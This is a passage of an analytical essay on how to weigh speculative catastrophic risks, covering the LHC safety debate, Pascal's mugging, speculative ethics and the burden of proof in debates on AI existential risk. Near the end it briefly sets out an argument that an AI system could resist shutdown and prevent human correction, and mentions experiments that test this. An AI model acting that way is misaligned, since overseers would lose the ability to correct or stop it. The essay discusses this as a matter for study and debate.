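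The council can find many more cracks if it first has the letters sorted cheaply. Suppose a junior engineer can skim them for £5 each, or £50,000 in total, discarding 99 per cent of the mistaken ones and keeping 90 per cent of the correct ones. About ten letters are correct, so nine of those remain along with about 100 mistaken ones, and each remaining letter has roughly a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The other £150,000 pays for seven surveys, which would find 0.46 cracks on average, nearly sixty times as many as without the sorting.

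There are too many strange claims to examine each one fully, so it is reasonable to refuse most of them a full examination. But a claim that has survived a competent first look is less improbable than the rest, and the number of other claims is not a good reason to refuse it one.

Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, proposes that the effort spent checking a claim should be proportional to how likely the claim seems beforehand, how important it would be if true, and how much later effort the investigation could save. Most people would fund astronomers to study a nearby asteroid if experts disagreed about whether it would hit the Earth, but would spend nothing on the risk that somebody might summon a demon. The post adds that risks to humanity's existence are important enough to deserve some effort even when they seem too improbable to consider. That can't be right for all of them,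 since a demon might also end the world. When thousands of claims have equally high stakes, the choice of which to examine has to depend on probability and cost. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann similarly objects that speculative ethics uses up concern needed for existing technologies.

### Fears about the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, built it to smash protons or lead nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before CERN switched it on in September 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth.

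Similar fears had arisen in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how Walter Wagner wrote to Scientific American about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it was not credible that the machine would produce any. But he also discussed strangelets, and although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", he seems to have started a new fear. Questions about the machine's safety then spread through the media.

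A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it had converted the whole planet. Strangelets that decayed quickly would be harmless, and ordinary nuclei would repel positively charged ones.

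The black-hole fear also depended on unproven physics. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the force between two protons is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which could make gravity much stronger over tiny distances. Even then, physicists expected the black holes to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed directly. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that two physicists had suggested using accelerators to test the theory of Hawking radiation. Critics then began to ask whether anyone could simply assume the black holes would evaporate.

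Several people went to court. Wagner, by then a retired radiation safety officer in Hawaii, sued with Luis Sancho, a science writer in Barcelona. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). According to the ABA Journal, she ruled that American funding for the collider was too small to give the court jurisdiction under environmental law. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Wagner on appeal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle him to sue, and that a ruling in his favour would not have affected CERN, which was not a party to the case.

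European courts were no more receptive. The European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the launch, although Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* notes that it had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's appeal because she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. She tried again in Münster, where the judges found no reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). Unlike the American judges, who had decided only who could sue whom, the German courts did consider the danger, but they relied on what physicists had already concluded.

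Some physicists had meanwhile lost patience. The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* reported that members of the collider team had received death threats. Brian Cox, a particle physicist at the University of Manchester, told the Radio Times, a British listings magazine, that the doomsday stories were "conspiracy theory rubbish". He then called anyone who thinks the LHC will destroy the world a vulgar name, which the magazine printed with asterisks. Astroengine's *A Statement By Professor Brian Cox* explains that Cox was responding to the death threats. The blog had earlier repeated the insult approvingly, in a post that drew so many readers that the site went down for twenty minutes.

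Cox insulted people who think that the collider *will* destroy the world. The objection in a second post on Practical Ethics is that few people believed this. Several Oxford researchers thought only that the slim chance deserved serious attention, and the post raises the question of whether the insult applied to them too. Cox did say that a faked Moon landing was more likely than the LHC destroying the world, but not how likely he thought either was.

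### How the physicists answered

CERN's management had already asked five physicists to review the collider's safety. Their paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), began with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a particle at rest, the collision is at least as energetic as one between protons in the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth's surface per second. Over the Earth's whole surface (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its 4.5-billion-year history, that amounts to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiment. The Earth had therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

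The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever they produce flies on at nearly the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth might have survived countless fast black holes because they passed straight through, in which case its survival wouldn't show that a slow one would be safe.

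In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) spent nine months examining what would happen if black holes failed to evaporate, though they thought this exceedingly unlikely. If such a black hole had an electric charge, electrical forces would slow it down as it passed through matter. The Earth could stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, roughly the energy of one proton in an LHC beam, and the Sun could stop heavier ones. Since the Earth and the Sun have both survived for billions of years, stable charged black holes cannot be dangerous.

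Only gravity would act on a neutral black hole, so it could pass through both the Earth and the Sun without stopping. A stable black hole could be neutral only if some process removed its charge without letting it evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed this, but they assumed it anyway and calculated how fast such a black hole would grow inside the Earth.

The answer depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary weak form. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), even the fastest justifiable growth would take longer than the Sun has left. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger sooner. In one version with six dimensions of space and time, the lower limit on the growth time was only tens of thousands of years.

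For those cases they turned to white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have made such black holes on a white dwarf's surface, and these would have consumed the star from within. Astronomers know that some white dwarfs have lasted a billion years or more. If gravity stayed strong beyond about 15 ångströms, the black holes would have destroyed them much sooner. Their survival therefore rules out every distance above 15 ångströms, and slow growth makes every distance below 200 harmless. Because the two ranges overlap, no dangerous distance remains. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so that errors would tend to exaggerate the danger. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provided a further check.

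Ellis and colleagues responded to the fear of strangelets with measurements from RHIC, which had been running for years. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature, so they compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected the LHC to be at least as hot, with fewer of the ingredients a strangelet needs. The Moon provided separate evidence, because it has no atmosphere to protect it and heavy cosmic-ray nuclei have struck heavy nuclei in its surface for billions of years without converting it into strange matter.

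### Mockery and calculation

Physicists both mocked the black-hole fear and answered it with calculations, which provided nearly all the justification for rejecting it. The New York Sun reported that scientists called the fear "complete nonsense" and pointed out that cosmic rays had not destroyed the planet. Their conclusion was right, but the cosmic-ray argument alone could not rule out a slow, neutral black hole. Someone had to take the fear seriously to find that gap and close it.

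Cox's remark was still some evidence for a layman, who could infer that a particle physicist was very confident. Cox may have been relying on the safety papers, which had appeared three months earlier. But a Radio Times reader could not tell from the insult whether he was, or what would have changed his mind.

Examining the risk also produced calculations that other physicists could reuse, which ridiculing it would not have done. When some physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the energy of the LHC, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis at the higher energy and added ways of producing black holes in space that earlier work had not considered.

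The study was probably worth doing even if everyone involved expected to find nothing. Suppose it had a one-in-a-billion chance, an invented figure, of preventing the destruction of the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive, it would have saved 6.5 lives on average, for nine months' work by two physicists. A critic could fairly worry about independence, since four of the five members of the safety group worked at CERN and Michelangelo Mangano helped to write both papers. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that a committee of outside scientists reviewed and endorsed the group's report.

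### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that even a good safety report could not settle the matter. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may be wrong. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

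P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is unsound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

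Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when administering drugs, even though lives depend on it. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues suggest, based on such figures, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

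An argument can also fail because its model or background theory is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

Safety arguments for colliders have also had flaws. The RHIC analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if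 most had not. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that later advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reassurance about black holes.

A probability can be too small to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk at Oxford in which Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure might be right if the physics is correct, but it cannot be anyone's overall estimate unless they are almost infinitely confident in the physics.

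Ord and colleagues then worked out how low the risk from the LHC would have to be for it to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is unsound, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and they called for more analysis before the collider ran.

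Ord and colleagues' case is weakest on how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. Finding a mistake in the argument only returns a person to what they had reason to believe without it. Someone who had put the chance of the collider destroying the Earth at one in ten million could return to that estimate. Multiplied by a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, it gives one in 100 billion. The earlier estimate needs its own defence, which is what Ord and colleagues were asking for. They also accepted that independent arguments can greatly reduce the danger, and praised Giddings and Mangano for using several, each of which would still support the conclusion if the one before it failed.

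The formula also applies to someone who says "that is absurd" and means that the chance is zero. Let A now mean that this verdict is sound. If the speaker is right in 99 per cent of such verdicts, and the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real when the verdict is wrong, the probability of the danger is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. To bring it below one in a million, the speaker would have to be wrong less than once in 50,000 verdicts, and hardly anyone has a record that could support that. The same reasoning also lowers the probability of a disaster that someone considers certain, since their argument may be unsound too.

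### Pascal's mugging

If every verdict might be mistaken, every wild story keeps some small probability. Critics worried that the argument made by Ord and colleagues would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not help with a person who makes a specific threat.

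Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, called the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The victim hardly believes him, but if she multiplies the number of deaths by even a tiny probability, the expected loss is far greater than five dollars. If she thinks the chance is one in a trillion, he can threaten a trillion trillion people, and if she lowers the chance, he can name a bigger number. Nick Bostrom wrote a version in which the mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon and persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

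Nearly everyone thinks the victim should keep her money, but it is hard to say why. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the number of people at stake rises, because in a world with that many people, hardly anyone could decide the fate of all the others. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because otherwise they could lose everything pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never receive.

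Monton's rule protects the victim, but it needs a threshold, and people can get around a threshold by describing a risk differently. Suppose someone ignores every chance below 1 in a million, and a factory has 10,000 separate faults, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing an explosion. He would ignore every fault and so accept about a 0.5 per cent chance of an explosion. He can avoid this by adding the chances together first, but then he needs a rule for which risks to add.

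Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous payoffs has unwelcome implications. In one example, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. Somebody offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. If she accepts 50,000 such trades, she will almost certainly die at once, because her chance of getting any extra life will be less than one in a billion trillion.

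She can accept all the trades, which seems reckless. She can refuse one of them, but then she gives up a vastly greater reward to avoid a minute increase in risk. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before it although the last is worse than the first, but then she must reject the principle that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Under Monton's rule, she must refuse a trade at some point. Its defenders can reasonably call this the least bad choice, but that does not resolve the paradox.

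### One in a trillion and one in twenty

These puzzles arise when the probability is so small that only an enormous stake makes it matter. A 1 in 20 chance is much larger. It is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Any threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude many ordinary dangers. A 1 in 20 chance can also matter without an astronomical stake. If a bridge carrying 100 people had that chance of collapsing, the danger to those people would be enough reason to close it, without considering future generations.

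*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where it says the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. It also answers the objection that nobody can measure such probabilities, arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

A claimed probability may be wrong. The mugger could claim that his threat had a 1 in 20 chance of coming true, and his victim would be right not to believe him. The listener should use the probability she has reason to accept. But suppose she thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that a group of specialists is right to put a danger at 5 per cent, and that there is otherwise no danger. Her own estimate should then be 1 in 2,000, which is still half a billion times greater than one in a trillion. A critic who compares the warning to Pascal's mugging has to show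 that the probability is tiny, and that requires an argument about the danger itself.

Even if a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance that one reader prevents it by spending an evening on the argument may be one in a billion or less. She can reasonably leave the work to other people, as long as some of them are doing it. A government deciding whether anyone should study the danger has a much greater chance of affecting the outcome, so it does not have the same excuse.

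## Should risks of technologies that do not yet exist be discussed at all?

Nobody can inspect a technology that has not been built, whereas the town council could send a surveyor to its dam, and the physicists who assessed the collider knew in detail what the machine would do. Some philosophers conclude that ethicists should leave unbuilt technologies alone and spend their time on the ones people already use.

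In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) made this case about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He criticised ethicists who debated whether people would have a right to immortality, or how to protect privacy once machines could read thoughts. He objected to enthusiasts and opponents alike, because both treated the technology as if it were on its way.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

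In one of his examples, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thinks enthusiasts slide from this to a different claim, that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The second claim drops the "if", although nobody has shown that the treatment is possible. He calls this "foreshortening" the conditional.

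Suppose a treatment for ageing would have a 90 per cent chance of causing a social crisis if it existed, and there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone will develop it this century. The chance of a crisis from this source is then 0.9 per cent. Someone who makes the mistake of foreshortening the conditional assumes the treatment will exist, and so talks as if the chance were 90 per cent.

Extrapolation can also lead people to treat a hypothetical technology as an expected one. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by the time of the workshop. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replies that spelling by concentration may not be a step towards transmitting thoughts, in which case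 there is no trend to extrapolate. He also thinks that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build.

He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's practical complaint is that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists worried about mind-reading machines, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, which could alter a patient's mood as soon as they were switched on. He does not object to imaginary technologies in thought experiments, which don't require anyone to believe in them. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, similarly accepts speculation as part of thinking about the future, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests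 on and don't call it applied ethics.

Nordmann also objects that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as creatures quite unlike what they are. This may be a problem for debates about human enhancement, but it has little force against warnings of disaster, because people understand well enough what it would mean for everyone to die.

### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones reduce her main argument to three steps. Some possible futures would be very harmful or very good. People ought to work out which are which, so that they can avoid the harmful and pursue the good, and this requires ethical judgement. Therefore ethicists ought to consider possible futures. If they waited for each technology to arrive, scientists would develop it without moral guidance, and ethicists could only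 deal with the problems afterwards.

King and colleagues object that the first step covers only some possibilities. They argue that to find out which ones matter, somebody would have to imagine and evaluate all of them, and there are infinitely many. But Roache doesn't need every possibility to be evaluated in full. Ethicists can discard most scenarios after a brief look, as the junior engineer did with the letters about dams.

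King and colleagues respond better to Roache's examples. Roache describes a child trapped in a cave who is probably dead, and says that people would be horrified if nobody sent a rescue team. King and colleagues add more children in other caves, with too few rescuers to search every cave at once, so the team should first go where it is most likely to succeed. Roache also cites total antibiotic resistance as a future problem that deserves attention now. King and colleagues reply that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so a person concerned only with current problems would already have had enough reason to work on it. They concede, though, that preparing would have been right even if resistance had not yet hurt anyone.

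They take a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. They would normally give priority to current and imminent problems, but would let a speculative one compete for attention according to how likely it is and how much harm or good it could do.

The Human Genome Project supports this compromise. It spent 5 per cent of its budget on studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge, including how employers and health insurers might use it. Francis Collins, who directed the American genome institute, speculated in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would routinely prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. His forecast was wrong about the date, since by 2010 doctors were doing this far less than he had imagined. But King and colleagues think that the early work it encouraged helped people to write suitable guidelines and laws.

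So Nordmann is right that people should not drop the "if", but they can keep it and still discuss the "then". He also suggests that reasonable extrapolations can be recognised by whether they underlie research that somebody is already funding. In 2007 his examples of the incredible included a remark by Nick Bostrom that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Several companies now raise money by promising to build machines that outperform people at most work, so by Nordmann's criterion that prospect is open to debate. He would want the debate to concern what the companies are doing and claiming now. That is a sensible place to start, but it is hard to judge the companies' promises without asking what would happen if they kept them.

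### Hansson on mere possibility

Someone can acknowledge that a technology is hypothetical and still argue badly, by offering no reason to expect the harm except that it could happen. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, calls this a mere possibility argument. Someone using its negative form argues that nobody should do A because it can lead to B, and B should not happen. The positive form is an argument for doing A because it can lead to something good.

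The mere possibility of harm is sometimes a good enough argument against an action. Hansson imagines a visitor to a weapons factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and says he will pull the trigger for fun. Another visitor tells him not to, because it may be loaded. It would be foolish to wait for better evidence that it is.

People can argue against almost anything by naming a harm it might cause. Any new drug might have an unforeseen lethal side effect, and almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in war. People mention only a few of the endless possibilities, and if only one side of a dispute has passionate campaigners, those few will all seem to support the same conclusion. Hansson therefore recommends looking for other possibilities, especially ones that support the opposite conclusion. If an equally good argument supports the opposite precaution,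 the original argument gives no guidance.

Hansson applies this to the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Andrew Wakefield made the claim in a 1998 article that rested on falsified data, but campaigners still say that the vaccine might cause autism. Hansson concedes that science cannot rule this out with mathematical certainty. He then asks whether autism is more common among vaccinated people, and studies have found no difference. Next he asks whether anyone has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause autism, and nobody has.

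That leaves only the possibility that the vaccine causes autism through some unknown mechanism. But an unknown mechanism might equally connect autism with skipping ropes, merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream. It might also make the vaccine protect children from autism, so that avoiding it would be the dangerous choice. A parent has no more reason to fear that the vaccine causes autism than to hope that it prevents it, so neither possibility should affect the decision. The decision should rest on the vaccine's known benefit, which is that it prevents measles, an illness that can lead to a fatal brain disease.

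Hansson rejects the claim completely, but only after looking for evidence and for a mechanism and finding neither. He then compares it with the opposite possibility, that the vaccine protects against autism. If vaccinated children had turned out to have twice the rate of autism, the two possibilities would no longer have been equally plausible, and saying that the vaccine might be protective would have been a poor reply. Ord and colleagues relied on the same kind of balance between opposite possibilities in their reply about the dropped pencil.

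The visitor's warning about the pistol passes the test because everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, and nobody can offer a comparable reason to think that pulling the trigger would save the man's life.

A bare claim that AI might exterminate humanity is no better than a bare claim that it might save humanity, say by stopping a pandemic. But people who warn about AI usually offer a mechanism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common version. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, so its goal may differ from what its makers wanted. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. A system much more capable than people might then prevent them from correcting it. Any of these steps may be false, but a critic who wants to offset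 them with an opposite possibility needs reasons of similar weight.

Hansson also warns that fears can persist after the evidence stops supporting them. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from giving blood for life, because of HIV. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but in 2020 Hansson reported that many countries still had one. His other example is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers voluntarily postponed some experiments with it in July 1974. In February 1975 they agreed that the dangers were manageable and resumed with safeguards, yet activists were still describing genetic engineering as unknown and potentially disastrous more than four decades later. Such lingering fear is a drawback of raising an alarm. Even so, the scientists had discussed a harm that nobody had observed, and they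 needed only seven months to agree on how to continue.

### Are such warnings untestable?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, objected in 2023 that people who predict an AI catastrophe have no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. Extraordinary claims, on this view, need extraordinary proof. As a case against regulation, the objection about testing needs roughly these premises:

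1. If nobody can test a claim, it is not scientific.
2. Nobody can test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. Governments should not restrict a technology because of a claim that is not scientific.

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that are supposed to lead to it. For example, they can give an existing AI system a task and a chance to interfere with its own shutdown, then count how often it does so. If systems never interfered, however capable they became, the warning that AI could cause extinction would lose much of its support. These tests could not settle how a far more capable system would behave, but they could make one answer more likely than another.

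The third premise would rule out too much. Nobody can test whether a full nuclear war would end civilisation, but governments still try to avoid one. Officials have to assess the risk from what they know about individual effects, such as how cities burn and how smoke affects sunlight.

It is reasonable to demand extraordinary proof before believing that a catastrophe will happen. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true should raise the probability to about 2 per cent, and should still expect no catastrophe. But if the catastrophe is the failure of a dam, the original chance of 1 in 1,000 was already enough to justify surveying it. The proof needed to justify a precaution depends on the cost of the precaution and the harm it might prevent.

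### Who has the burden of proof?

Andreessen's standard also applies to people who say that AI will be safe. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. It found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about present facts. The paper covers only one podcast and does not judge whether the premises are true, but its examples show how much both sides rely on predictions.

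Yann LeCun expects people to have personal AI assistants that are at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that block manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. Nobody has built such an assistant, so this too is a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison overstates his case, because no law rules out control in the way that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that disaster is likely, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand for ever either.

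If failing to prove a case means losing the debate, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof, because anyone who must prove either that AI will be catastrophic or that it will be safe will fail.

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of exploiting this. Bostrom had written that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison seems unfair, because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas nobody had comparable evidence that AI would take thousands of years. Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, which does not require the two outcomes to be equally likely. Nordmann's complaint applies better to a passage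 that Hansson quotes from Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who suggest treating most such technological possibilities "as reasonable until proven otherwise". That rule would count nearly every proposed technology as reasonable, since hardly anyone can prove that a future technology is impossible.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a post that forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, do not carry an especially heavy burden of proof. One of his reasons was that the present is a very unusual time, with economic growth far faster than in most of human history, so a forecast should not seem outlandish merely because it predicts another great change. This is a fair answer to someone who assumes that the future will resemble the past few decades. But a period of rapid change could bring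 many things other than AI, so the argument is not evidence for AI in particular. It also concerns only whether the technology will arrive, and a person could accept all of it and still expect the technology to be harmless.

Neither side in a dispute about what will happen should be believed by default, and each has to give reasons for the probability it assigns. But when people have to act before they know the answer, they can assign the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse and who is better placed to find out. Criminal courts acquit when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, partly because the companies can run trials and patients cannot. Courts and regulators can follow these rules without believing that most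 defendants are innocent or that most new medicines are dangerous.

On those grounds, the developers of a new technology should carry much of the burden of proof if the harm would be irreversible, because they know the machine best and a delay usually does less harm than a catastrophe. But people can also die because of a delay, for instance if the technology would have cured a disease. And if anyone could impose the burden just by naming a possible disaster, developers could build very little. So whoever gives the warning should first have to offer a mechanism that passes Hansson's test. Once she has, the developers should respond to it, and "you can't prove it" is no longer an adequate reply.

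### The distraction argument

Nordmann's argument that concern is scarce and should not be wasted on speculative futures has become one of the most common objections to discussing extinction from AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe a dispute between two stereotyped camps. People concerned with bias, inequality and the treatment of workers complain that existential risk takes money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing. People concerned with loss of control reply that working only on present harms may be futile if a much larger disaster is coming, and they dispute the claimed imbalance in resources.

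Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate legislation on future AI.

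The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Extra money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Many executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society who do not share their financial interests.

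These replies show that the argument lacks support, but its conclusion could still be true. Talk of enormously powerful machines may explain some of the investment even if ChatGPT explains most of it, and a statement signed by many academics can still give executives more influence over policy.

Even if existential risk distracts from present harms, it could still be real and deserve some of the attention it takes. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Time spent on that risk is wasted if the chance is negligible, but if it is 5 per cent, some of that time is well spent, and present harms might even be the distraction. So people need to know how likely the danger is before they can say that it gets too much attention.

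Attention can be scarce in a small field. King and colleagues cite Tamra Lysaght and Alastair Campbell's argument that ethicists writing about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and largely neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women. But scientists were already destroying embryos. A topic can crowd out others without being speculative, so telling ethicists to avoid speculation would not have prevented that neglect.

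Warnings about catastrophic risks from AI do not seem to distract the public from its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported large online survey experiments on this in the journal PNAS in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, while worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation stayed about the same. In general, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms.

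This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because the participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. The experiments also measured what people said they worried about. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a foundation has limited grant money and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. To test the distraction argument in these institutions, researchers would have to compare how budgets and legislative time changed as existential risk became more prominent, and separate that effect from the effect of AI's growing importance.

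## Which early warnings were ridiculed, and what became of them?

Disputes about unbuilt technology are hard to judge while they last, but some older ones are now settled or nearly settled. People laughed at warnings that atomic energy could become a weapon, that synthetic pesticides were poisoning wildlife, and that tiny self-copying machines could consume the living world. They also laughed at warnings about asteroids, which are a natural hazard but a useful comparison.

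### Atomic energy

The chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford studied radioactivity together at McGill University. According to *The Central Role of Energy*, a history of Soddy's ideas, they had established by 1903 that atoms store more than a million times as much energy as any source previously known on Earth. Nobody could speed up its release, and only the heaviest elements seemed to release it.

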